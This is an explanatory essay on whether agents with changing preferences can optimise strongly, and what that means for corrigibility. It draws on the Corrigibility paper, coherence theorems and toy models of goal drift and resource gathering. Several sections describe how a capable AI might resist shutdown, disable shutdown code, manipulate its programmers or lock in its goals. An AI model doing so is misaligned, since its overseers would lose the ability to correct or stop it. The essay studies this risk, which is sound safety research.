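# Can an agent with unstable preferences optimise strongly, and what does that mean for the corrigibility of AGI?

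## What do strong optimisation, stable preferences and corrigibility mean?

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its authorised overseers shut it down or change it, without working against them. AI safety researchers study it because a very capable system might resist. In the usual argument for expecting resistance, an agent has one fixed objective and protects it because, if it lost the objective, it would no longer bring it about. It is less clear that capable agents have to be like that. The question matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

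Suppose an artificial agent spends March trying to win chess tournaments and wins nearly all of them. In April it has no interest in chess and maps the floor of the Atlantic instead, just as well. In May it will pursue something else. Is this agent a strong optimiser? If its operators decide in March to rewrite it, would it have any reason to stop them, given that its objective will be gone by April?

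The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a similar question about AGI in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, using people as the example. Human goals often change, and people often permit or even welcome the change, yet humans became far more capable than other apes. "Optimisation" and "unstable preferences" can each mean several things, so both terms need defining before we can draw conclusions from this example.

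### Utility functions and goals

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A chess player's might be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it compares their expected utilities. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A move with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing has an expected utility of 0.6, so this player prefers it to a certain draw.

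To choose between gambles, an agent can need numbers for how much each outcome is worth, not just a ranking from worst to best. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay on how to quantify optimisation, gives an example. An agent ranks five outcomes from A (worst) to E (best) and must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected value of 2.4. The ranking stays the same if E is worth 5 or 3.5 instead, but the second gamble's expected value becomes 3.0 in the first case, making it the better choice, and 2.1 in the second, making it the worse one.

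The numbers have no natural unit or zero point, so doubling them all or adding seven to each doesn't change any of the agent's choices. The agent also doesn't need to store the numbers internally. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This kind of consistency is called coherence.

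A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, a chess player makes a move to win a game, in order to win a tournament, and then uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to a supermarket for milk. If the player wants the milk for its own sake, all the earlier goals are instrumental. "Objective" is a looser term for whatever the agent is steering towards at a given time, whether or not anybody could write it down as a utility function.

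### Two accounts of optimisation

The best-known attempt to put a number on optimisation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by the agent's preferences. Count those that rank at least as high as the outcome the agent in fact achieved, and divide by the total. That gives the size of the target the agent hit, as a share of the whole space. The optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

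optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

With 1,024 possible outcomes, all counted equally, the values run like this:

| Place of the outcome in the ranking | Share of outcomes at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2nd | 2/1,024 | 9 bits |
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024th (last) | 1 | 0 bits |

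Each additional bit halves the target. If some outcomes are more likely than others, one can weight each by its probability without the agent. In that case, 10 bits means that a result at least this good had a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without the agent.

If the ranking is reversed, the same outcome goes from the best of 1,024 to the worst, and the score drops from 10 bits to 0, even though the agent did nothing differently. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, confirms more generally that an action's average score is zero only if the action is certain to produce the worst outcome.

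Measuring optimisation requires first choosing a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrates his measure with a switch that decides whether the world survives. Someone forces the switch into the right position, unavoidably giving off a photon of waste heat. This is optimisation if the ranking is about the world's survival. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether a different mind might see only a photon-maximiser that hit a switch by accident. An agent whose preferences change raises the same difficulty without a second mind, since it has one ranking in March and another in April. A shelf of chess trophies may correctly score 10 bits by the March ranking and 1 bit by the April one.

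If we can choose any ranking, we can make up one that puts a given outcome first, and then any series of accidents counts as strong optimisation. Yudkowsky's answer is that a ranking must help us predict, so telling someone what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what then happens. The chess-then-mapping agent passes this test easily, because "chess in March, the sea floor in April" is a short message that predicts thousands of separate acts. Something that needs a new ranking for each act fails, because the list of rankings would be as long as the list of acts. An agent that changes its objective is therefore different from one that merely behaves erratically, although the distinction becomes less clear as the changes become more frequent.

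The measure has other weaknesses, and it does not measure intelligence. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now hit targets that Einstein cannot, but he is no cleverer than before. Another described a machine whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next flip. It scores only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds vast infrastructure around a star to make sure the coin is gone.

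The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the worst and best outcomes scores about 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2. Attempts to fix this have made little progress. The same essay proves that any measure meeting six natural-seeming requirements is just the expected value of a rescaled utility function, so bits are more useful for illustrating optimisation than for measuring it.

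Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of optimisation on robustness instead of improbability. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Another example is builders putting up a house, who replace a wall if someone removes it overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one makes them all come to rest somewhere else.

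Flint treats an agent and its surroundings as one physical system, without assuming that it divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A tree counts as an optimising system, though it has no mind and no separate part that does the optimising. Systems can also meet the definition to different degrees. A barrier stops a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a capable robot looking after the ball can get it over the barrier, so the system that includes the robot is more robust.

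Like Yudkowsky's measure, the definition requires a target, in this case a target set that stays the same through the disturbance. The agent with monthly objectives satisfies it within March and again within April, but not over the whole spring with either month's target. Flint considers adding a time limit, so that a system counts if it tends towards its target up to some time T. He does so because every physical system eventually runs down, but the change also suits an agent with temporary objectives rather well.

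Strong optimisation, in the sense that matters for AI risk, draws on both accounts. It means reliably bringing about outcomes that rank very high by some objective and would be very unlikely without the agent. Winning the lottery is an excellent and improbable outcome, but it doesn't make the winner a strong optimiser, because they can't win reliably.

### Corrigibility

The term got its standard definition from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper with Yudkowsky among its authors. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

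1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself, and it creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

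A passive agent might meet the requirement of tolerance, but an agent that notices a broken shutdown button and says nothing fails the third requirement. The core condition is simply that a corrigible agent accepts shutdown or modification by its authorised overseers and does not work against it.

In 2015 programmers could stop and modify any AI system, but Soares and colleagues note that resistance to shutdown becomes a problem only once an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the shutdown button, or building other agents that have no button. A weak system would look docile even if it had an incentive to resist. They want an agent with no such incentive, and think it unwise to build one that wants to resist but lacks the ability. They expect the incentive to arise by default, because an agent will usually do better by its current utility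 function if it keeps maximising it.

Soares and colleagues study corrigibility through a small model of an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for the agent's utility function. It must give the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise pursue its ordinary task. The agent must have no reason to cause the press because an agent that valued shutdown too highly, and could not reach the button, might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. None of the utility functions that Soares and colleagues tried met all five conditions.

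### Four things called unstable preferences

When an agent switches from one activity to another, observers may say that its preferences have changed, which could mean any of four things.

An agent whose preferences seem to change may only have learned something. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would switch drugs if the evidence changed. Such an agent can look very flexible, but its terminal goal, the only thing its operators want to change, stays the same, so it would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging people. Philosophers and economists call belief-driven change doxastic preference change, which the essay collection *Preference Change* (2009) treats as standard material.

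An agent's preferences may also depend on the situation. In a reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, one reader suggested that real learning systems have something like a spread of possible goals, which depends strongly on the circumstances. Whether such preferences count as unstable depends largely on how the outcomes are described. Someone who wants silence in libraries and noise at concerts has one stable preference about which sound belongs where. The preference is unstable only if the person ranks the same complete outcomes differently after walking from the library to the concert hall, and now wishes the library were loud too.

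Preferences can also drift slowly. Franz Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling Change in Individual Characteristics*, gives the example of a taste for Mozart that changes through listening to Mozart. The listener's preference ranking changes over some years, without a single moment when one ranking replaces another. Strictly, drift is change that neither the agent nor its overseers chose, so someone who listens to the operas in order to acquire the taste is not drifting.

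Finally, a single change may replace an agent's preferences. Flint gives the example of a robot that works to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone flips the sign on a few critical computations in its code, the robot works to get the ball to the highest point instead. The change is physically microscopic, and the robot still moves balls as well as before. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target and leave it equally robust.

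It may not be possible to distinguish these cases by behaviour alone. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, which would make the distinction even harder to draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, though philosophers still dispute what the economists' concept is. Under his definition, the agent that changes from opiates to stimulants would have changed its preferences as surely as the robot did. For corrigibility, the two cases are very different. The relevant changes are those in terminal preferences, meaning the agent's ranking of final outcomes, whether they come by drift, by replacement or with a change of situation. Changes that come only from new beliefs do not count.

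Instability also differs from incoherence. As nostalgebraist notes, whether an AGI must have consistent preferences is a separate question from whether it must have fixed ones. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent even if those preferences never change. The agent with monthly objectives can be fully coherent within each month.

### Capability, stability and corrigibility

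Capability, preference stability and corrigibility are separate properties, and assessing each takes different evidence. Capability is how well an agent can bring about whatever outcome it is aiming at. It can be judged by giving the agent an aim and seeing how improbable a success it can produce and how much interference it can overcome. Preference stability is how far an agent's terminal preferences, meaning its preferences over final outcomes, stay the same over time and across situations. Assessing it requires comparing those preferences at different points. Corrigibility is whether the agent accepts correction. Assessing it requires knowing what the agent does when its overseers try to switch it off and it could stop them.

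The agent that plays chess in March and maps the sea floor in April is highly capable and has unstable preferences. These traits don't determine whether it is corrigible, because it might let its operators rewrite it in the middle of a tournament or lock them out until the last game is over.

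## Does strong optimisation require a single objective that never changes?

In June 2022, nostalgebraist listed what people tend to assume when they argue that advanced AI would resist correction. In this picture, the AGI has one terminal goal, which is a fixed part of its structure, so nothing that happens inside the system can change it. An outermost loop, which nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, serves that goal by choosing which of the system's skills to use and when. The skills are strong optimisers for narrower ends, such as winning at chess, proving theorems or working out what somebody is thinking.

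Nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect the goal to be fixed. If an AI that wants paperclips also plays excellent chess, it plays well because of its chess routine, since the wish for paperclips contains no information about how to win. The same holds for broader skills such as planning, so one could in principle attach them to a different final goal, or to one goal after another, without making them worse. Humans seem to work like this, and nostalgebraist sees no sign that humans are more capable than other apes because they are closer to having a wrapper. A person can reason from a chess move to a carton of milk without such reasoning governing the rest of their life.

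The familiar arguments do not show that strong optimisation requires a fixed goal. An agent with a fixed goal has reason to protect it, but that doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal. Assuming that a superintelligence will choose the best action for its goal may also be wise, but it doesn't help us predict which goal it will have next week.

The chess routine does have to play to win until the game is over. If it played to lose on every second move, it would do terribly. A strong optimiser therefore needs an objective that lasts about as long as the task. Something must also decide when to play chess and when to do something else, but Nostalgebraist doubts whether this decision-maker has to maximise a goal that outlasts every task.

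Some readers replied that goals would stabilise as agents became more capable. Another defended the fixed goal as a simplification. If the goal is fixed, one can show that a mind of any capability could pursue a foolish-looking aim, which answers the objection that a smarter mind would reject such an aim. That is a good reason to study such minds, but the argument shows only that they are possible.

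### Strong coherence

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod gave the fixed-goal picture a name and a definition. Informally, a strongly coherent system has terminal goals that cannot change. More formally, its decisions are close to those of an agent that always picks the action a with the highest value of

E[U(s) | a]

where s is the resulting state of the world, U is a utility function over such states, and U is the same at every decision. Unlike ordinary coherence, strong coherence requires an agent's preferences to stay the same.

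DragonGod thinks that intelligent systems are unlikely to have a single objective that never changes, and points to evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, yet the animals it produced value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod prefers shard theory, an account by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner of how learning produces values. On this account, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, and a reward strengthens whichever influences were active when it came.

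The evolutionary evidence is stronger against a simple goal than against a fixed one. Someone who cares about twenty things and always weighs them the same way has a complicated utility function that never changes. Values that depend on context may also be stable if we count the context as part of the outcome. For example, a person can consistently want silence in libraries and noise at concerts.

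DragonGod called the post low-confidence speculation and asked for experiments. One commenter objected that people could deliberately build a fixed-goal optimiser by putting a mind inside a loop that checks every plan against one goal, which would work even if it might be inefficient. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a very capable system by hand, and that search processes such as training produce something else. Another commenter thought that agents would remove conflicts between their values over time without ever becoming maximisers of a single function. These are all predictions about what training and reflection produce. They would be unnecessary if there were a mathematical proof that capable agents must have one fixed utility function, and some writers on AI safety have argued as if the coherence theorems nearly provided one.

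### What the theorems require

The consistency conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are four axioms about an agent's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.
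- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

If an agent breaks any of the four, no utility function exists whose expected value it could be maximising.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that there are good reasons to think about advanced AI in terms of probabilities and expected utility. He starts with circular preferences, which break transitivity. Richard Ngo (2019) discusses an example in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started with $150 less, when it could have stayed put. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off overall even though it prefers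 to make each one. The agent's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently strong optimisation to remove such losses, at least where a human could have predicted them.

The pump works only if the agent has all three preferences at once. Suppose instead that it wants to be in San Jose on Monday, in Berkeley on Tuesday and in San Francisco on Wednesday. It makes the same trips and spends the same $150, but on each day its preferences can satisfy all four axioms. Ngo notes that the axioms apply to preferences at a single time, and that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He still doubts that a very intelligent AI would often change its utility function, but he bases this on the agent's incentives, not on a theorem.

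### Money pumps over time

A dealer can still try to profit from an agent whose preferences change on a known schedule. Suppose an agent wants to play chess in odd months and map the sea floor in even ones. It begins the year with a sonar set. In January it pays $100 to swap the sonar for a chess library, in February it pays $100 to swap back, and so on. By the end of December it has the sonar again and has spent $1,200.

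The agent had a chess library whenever it wanted to play chess and a sonar set whenever it wanted to map, so its exchanges weren't a money pump, though they look like one. A commuter who pays to travel to work and back also ends the day in the same place with less money. If the agent had refused every exchange, it would have had the wrong equipment for six months, so its strategy isn't dominated.

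The dealer's argument is stronger if the agent's changing preferences are about the same final outcome. An agent might care only about its money and about which item a museum receives on 31 December. In odd months it wants the museum to get the library, and in even months the sonar. After twelve exchanges, the museum gets the sonar. Without any exchanges, the museum would still have got the sonar, and the agent would have had $1,200 more. That would have been better by both its odd-month and its even-month preferences.

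To avoid the loss, though, the agent needs foresight rather than a fixed goal. In November it can see that in December it will reverse any exchange it makes now, so the exchange isn't worth $100. Knowing this, it has no reason to pay in September either, and the same reasoning applies back to January. Working backwards from the final decision like this is called backward induction. The agent keeps its money even though its preferences still change every month.

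Foresight doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose somebody offers the agent a $300 lock in November that would make an exchange in December impossible. If the agent cares enough about the library, it will pay $100 for the exchange and $300 for the lock. By both sets of preferences, it would have been better to make the exchange, skip the lock and leave the library alone in December. The agent couldn't choose that course in November because it couldn't count on itself to follow it in December. Two people with opposed wishes can waste money on locks in the same way, and we wouldn't conclude that either of them has inconsistent preferences.

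So a money pump over time can show that changing preferences lose an agent money, and that the agent may have reason to stop them changing. It can't show that the agent's preferences at any one time are defective, or that a capable agent must already have made them permanent. It shows even less when the change is unexpected, because an agent with a fixed goal can also lose money by failing to foresee events.

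### Does the objective have to be single?

The theorems may not even establish that an agent has one utility function at a given moment. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed the results that people usually cite and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its relatives identify the preferences that a utility function can represent, and they don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but these come from inconsistent degrees of belief. The complete class theorem covers dominated policies only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

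Much therefore depends on whether the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may well still have no preference, in which case it has a gap in its preferences. No single numerical scale can represent these preferences, because the egg alone and the egg with a dollar would both have to score the same as the album, but the egg with a dollar would also have to score higher than the egg alone.

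One money pump targets such gaps. The agent can take the egg with a dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. Since it has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, it may move on and then take the egg alone, ending up with a dollar less than it could have had. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down the egg with a dollar takes the album. He proves that the policy protects the agent from every pump of this type without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming and it can use backward induction. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for all four axioms, but Thornley points out that those for the other three assume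 completeness.

One commenter objected that real agents don't know which trades are coming. Thornley had already argued in the post that if an agent loses out through ignorance, its preferences need not be at fault. That is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI, since a training process that penalises losses will penalise them whether they come from ignorance or from gaps in the agent's preferences. But then the case for completeness rests on what the training process does rather than on the theorem.

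An agent could keep the same gaps in its preferences forever, so Thornley's argument leaves open whether those preferences change. Another critic replied that Thornley's agent does have a single utility function if outcomes include the agent's past choices. Thornley agrees that any agent can be redescribed like this, but replies that coherence arguments can't be used to predict anything until somebody specifies what the agent's preferences are about. For example, an agent might pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. A clever agent that cares about flavours should notice the waste and stop, but one that cares about sequences of trades has no reason to.

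### A utility function for any behaviour

Ngo distinguishes two ways of applying coherence to behaviour over time, which treat outcomes either as snapshots of the world at one instant or as whole histories. If outcomes are snapshots, the round trip through San Jose and Berkeley looks incoherent, but so do some sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single instant contains enough information to tell whether they succeeded. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since it comes back older and with memories of the trip. If outcomes are histories, no behaviour counts as incoherent, because an agent that goes round in a circle may simply prefer histories in which it does so. Ngo later lost confidence in the details of these two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

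Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct a utility function for any behaviour whatever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score more. A robot that only twitches maximises this function perfectly. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction added a correction for cases where the process can end early. In those cases, an agent might gain by departing from its usual behaviour once to keep the process going. To prevent this, the function must give 0 for every step after the first departure.

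Shah accepts that people may well build AI systems with goals, but he argues that nobody can infer goals from intelligence alone, or from the fact that a system maximises the expected value of some utility function. He thinks an agent explicitly programmed with a utility function probably would pursue goals in the ordinary sense, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

One reviewer answered that Yudkowsky's argument starts from agents that have goals and concludes that expected utility is the right way to model them. Read that way, the argument is sound, but it gives no reason to expect agents to have goals, let alone permanent ones. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence still pushes agents toward having goals. Others proposed considering only simple utility functions, since a lookup table for an arbitrary policy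 could be larger than the physical universe. This rules out Shah's stranger examples but does little to rule out an objective that changes on a schedule, because "chess in odd months, mapping in even ones" is not much longer than "chess".

### The agent that alternates

Suppose an agent runs a factory that can make 100 units a day of either product A or product B. For months it has made A on odd days and B on even days. At least two explanations fit this record.

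The agent may have one constant utility function over histories, which counts the units of A made on odd days and the units of B made on even days. In that case its preferences are stable, and it values the alternation itself. Or its utility function may change every midnight. On odd days it then wants as much A as possible to be made every day, odd or even, and on even days it wants the same for B.

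It is the morning of an odd day, with ten days of production left. The operators offer the agent a switch that will make it produce today's product every day from now on.

| What the agent wants this morning | Value without the switch | Value with the switch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on odd days, B on even days | 1,000 | 500 | Refuses |
| As much A as possible on every day | 500 | 1,000 | Accepts |

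The agent that values alternation would lose half of what it wants. The agent that wants A every day would double its total, and would give up almost 500 units of A to get the switch. If the operators had waited until the next morning, it would have been just as eager to fix its output at B. A third agent, which wants A today and has no interest in any other day, gets 100 units either way, so it has no reason to accept or refuse the switch.

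The operators can't use the months of production records to tell which of these agents they have, because none of the agents has had a chance to influence what the factory makes on other days. If the agent could have set the next day's machines in advance, one that wanted A every day would have set them to A, and the records would look different. Looking for a utility function that fits the records doesn't help either, because Shah's construction gives one that never changes in every case, even for an agent that alternates for months and then accepts the switch. To find out whether the agent would protect its alternation or end it, the operators have to offer it the switch or look inside it to see how it chooses.

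## How much can an agent achieve while its objective keeps changing?

In one answer to nostalgebraist's question, the pseudonymous TekhneMakre argued that the larger an agent's effect, the closer its behaviour comes to maximising one utility function. This is because an agent's actions add up to a large effect only if they push in roughly the same direction. TekhneMakre also thought that a mind whose aims keep shifting would still pursue most convergent instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any final goal, such as money, knowledge and computing power.

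If a goal takes many actions that build on each other, an agent with unstable preferences should achieve little, because it keeps abandoning or undoing its own work. But if it spends its time gathering resources that any later goal can use, it may lose almost nothing. The loss depends on how long its goals last compared with its projects, and on how much of its work is still useful after its goals change.

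### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, the first author of the *Corrigibility* paper, links success at long tasks to steady aims in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). When he wrote it, AI systems did badly at novel large-scale engineering projects and at long book series with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little that looked like desire. Soares thinks these two facts are more or less the same. Long projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so an agent that finishes one must get round each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it after a different target, it could not reliably hit the original one.

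Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this visible behaviour, whatever happens inside the system. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk as if it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This sense of wanting is close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, and it also comes in degrees.

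An agent's target may differ from the one its designers trained it towards. Like DragonGod, Soares points to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented birth control. Soares expects an AI that is good at long tasks to pursue some messy mix of targets that correlated with success in training, and to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. A later reviewer of Soares's essay replied that an agent can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and can put integrity first when the two conflict.

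The objective has to last as long as the task, as in nostalgebraist's chess routine. In the comments under Soares's essay, several readers asked whether it has to last longer than that. One pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. Another, much like nostalgebraist, distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one goal that governs a whole life.

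Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered asking a system which action would produce the most X, then asking it the same about Y. If it works just as well on Y, people can control what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses. A system may want X in the sense that it proposes strategies that adapt to obstacles when someone asks it for X, but it doesn't follow that it would undermine tests and safety measures to get X.

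Soares argued in an earlier comment that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan a long project in full beforehand. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments, for example, would need a branch for every possible result. One reader answered that you could ask the system again after each result. The system would then need no lasting goal of its own, but someone or something would have to keep asking it about the same goal. A program that repeatedly prompts a language model could do this. Another commenter noted that the model alone might then show no worrying kind of wanting, while the model and the program together did. Corporations also reach long-run goals that not every part of them wants.

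One commenter described having wants that form and dissolve without prompting any effort to preserve them. They compared these to an apple pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone else objected that the owner presumably wants money and status, and that those wants persist. That's fair if the owner makes pies only as a means to those ends. The first commenter suspected, without much confidence, that some wants fall in between, feeling intrinsic but still changing with experience, like a Go player's sense of an elegant move.

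Soares's argument therefore supports the claim that an agent needs a steady target for the length of a project, though something outside the agent may keep the target steady. We can't infer from it how much an agent loses if its target changes halfway through.

### A walk with a changing direction

A simple model can quantify the loss. This model and the resource model after it are illustrations made for this argument, and nobody has fitted either to a real agent.

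An agent walks along a straight line in steps of length 1. It wants to get as far as possible in one direction, but before each new step its preferred direction reverses with probability p. Its ability never changes, and it always steps in the direction it currently prefers. How far from its starting point will it be after N steps?

Let D be the root-mean-square distance. To find it, square the final distance in each of many runs, average the squares and take the square root. D² can be calculated by comparing every step with every other. A pair of steps in the same direction counts as +1, and a pair in opposite directions as −1. If there is one chance of a reversal between them, the average is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If there are n chances, it is (1 − 2p)ⁿ. There are N − n pairs of steps that are n apart, and each pair appears twice when we square the total. Each step also appears once with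 itself, which adds N. So

D² = N + 2 × the sum of (N − n)(1 − 2p)ⁿ, for n from 1 to N − 1.

Physicists call this a persistent random walk. *The active chiral random walk* (2026) works out the sum for a more general walk. If we write λ for 1 − 2p, its result becomes

D² = N + 2λ[(N − 1) − Nλ + λᴺ] ÷ (1 − λ)²

for any p above 0. If p is 0, D is simply N.

| Chance of reversal per step | D after 10 steps | D after 100 steps | D after 1,000 steps |
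|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 75 | 307 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 41 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

On a walk of 100 steps with p at 0.01, the agent can expect about one reversal and loses a quarter of the distance. With p at 0.5, each step is equally likely to go in either direction. With p at 0.05, a goal lasts 20 steps on average, and the agent loses 15% of the distance on a walk of 10 steps, 59% on a walk of 100 and 86% on a walk of 1,000. The agent walks equally well on the longer walks but has more time to undo its earlier progress.

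*Diffusive-to-Ballistic transition in a Persistent Random Walk* (Pradhan, Roy and Ray, 2026) describes the same pattern. If the chance of reversal is constant, the walker travels nearly straight at first. In the long run it only diffuses, so it needs four times as many steps to get twice as far.

The distances in the table don't measure success by any of the agent's goals. They measure how far it has moved, which is what a bystander would see. The goal it had at the first step counts only progress in that first direction. By that ranking, its average score after 100 steps is

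(1 − λ¹⁰⁰) ÷ (1 − λ),

which is 43 for p = 0.01, 10 for p = 0.05 and 1 for p = 0.5. The goal it has at the last step gives the same three scores, because a walk with a constant chance of reversal looks the same backwards. So when p is 0.05, the agent typically ends up some 41 steps from where it began, but it has made only 10 steps of progress by its original ranking, and 10 by its final one.

A reversal is also the harshest possible change, since the new goal is the opposite of the old one. An agent that switches from chess to mapping doesn't undo its chess wins. Pradhan and colleagues extend the model to more dimensions, where a walker that changes direction usually turns sideways. With very many dimensions and p at 0.05, D after 100 steps is 56 instead of 41. That is still a large loss, because work on unrelated goals doesn't accumulate either, even when the agent undoes none of it.

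The chance of reversal may also fall with time, as it might for an agent whose goals settle with age. Pradhan and colleagues find that if the expected number of reversals stays finite however long the walk lasts, distance eventually grows in proportion to time again. The agent may not have to stop changing for this to happen. Suppose the chance of reversal before step t is 1/(2t), so that it is 5% before step 10 and 0.5% before step 100. Reversals then never stop altogether, but it follows from their equations that D² = t(t + 1)/2. D is therefore about 71% of the full distance after 100 steps, and still about 71% after 1,000.

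After 100 steps, this agent has made average progress of 50.5 towards the goal it has at the end, but only 5.2 towards the goal it started with. Its early goal changes mostly came before it had gone far, so its long straight stretches serve later goals. An agent like this can become very effective without ever making much progress towards its first goal.

### Resources that suit any goal

In the walking model, every action advances one goal and sets back another. TekhneMakre's point about convergent instrumental goals applies to actions that serve many goals at once. Suppose an agent spends 50 steps gathering resources that are equally useful for every goal it might have, and the resources double every 10 steps. It finishes with 2⁵ = 32 times as much as it began with.

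The agent's goal could instead change at random along the way, without the agent expecting it. If the best plan for every goal is to wait until step 50 and then spend everything, the agent invests at every step, regardless of its current goal. The changes affect what it finally buys but not how much its resources grow, so it still ends up with 32 times what it started with, even if its goal changes at every other step.

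The agent has done as well, judged by its ranking at step 50, as one that had the same goal all along. But it may have achieved nothing by the ranking it started with, because it might spend the whole fortune on sonar equipment when it set out to buy chess books. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power would also differ in this way depending on which ranking is used.

### When the agent expects to change

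An agent that knows its goals are unstable may not want to invest. Suppose it has a probability p of losing its present goal at each step, a lost goal never returns, and anything it buys later for a different goal is worth nothing by its present ranking. If it spends its resources now, it gets 1 unit of value. If it waits 50 steps, it gets 32 units, but only if it still has the same goal, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁵⁰. Investing is therefore better only if

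32(1 − p)⁵⁰ > 1,

so p must be below about 6.7% a step.

| Chance per step of losing the goal | Value of waiting, by the present goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 1% | 19 |
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 6.7% | about 1 |
| 10% | 0.16 |

The threshold doesn't depend on how long the agent waits. At each step, the resources grow by about 7.2%, while the chance that the agent will still want to use them for its present goal falls by a fraction p. If the growth doesn't make up for the risk over one step, it won't over 50 or 500.

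An agent that expects its preferences to change thus acts as if it had a discount rate, valuing a benefit less the later it arrives. It does so because it expects to have different tastes by the time its money is spent. This applies even if the agent is perfectly patient and certain to survive, and so lacks two common reasons for discounting. A donor who thinks their values might change faces the same choice when deciding whether to give now or to invest and give later.

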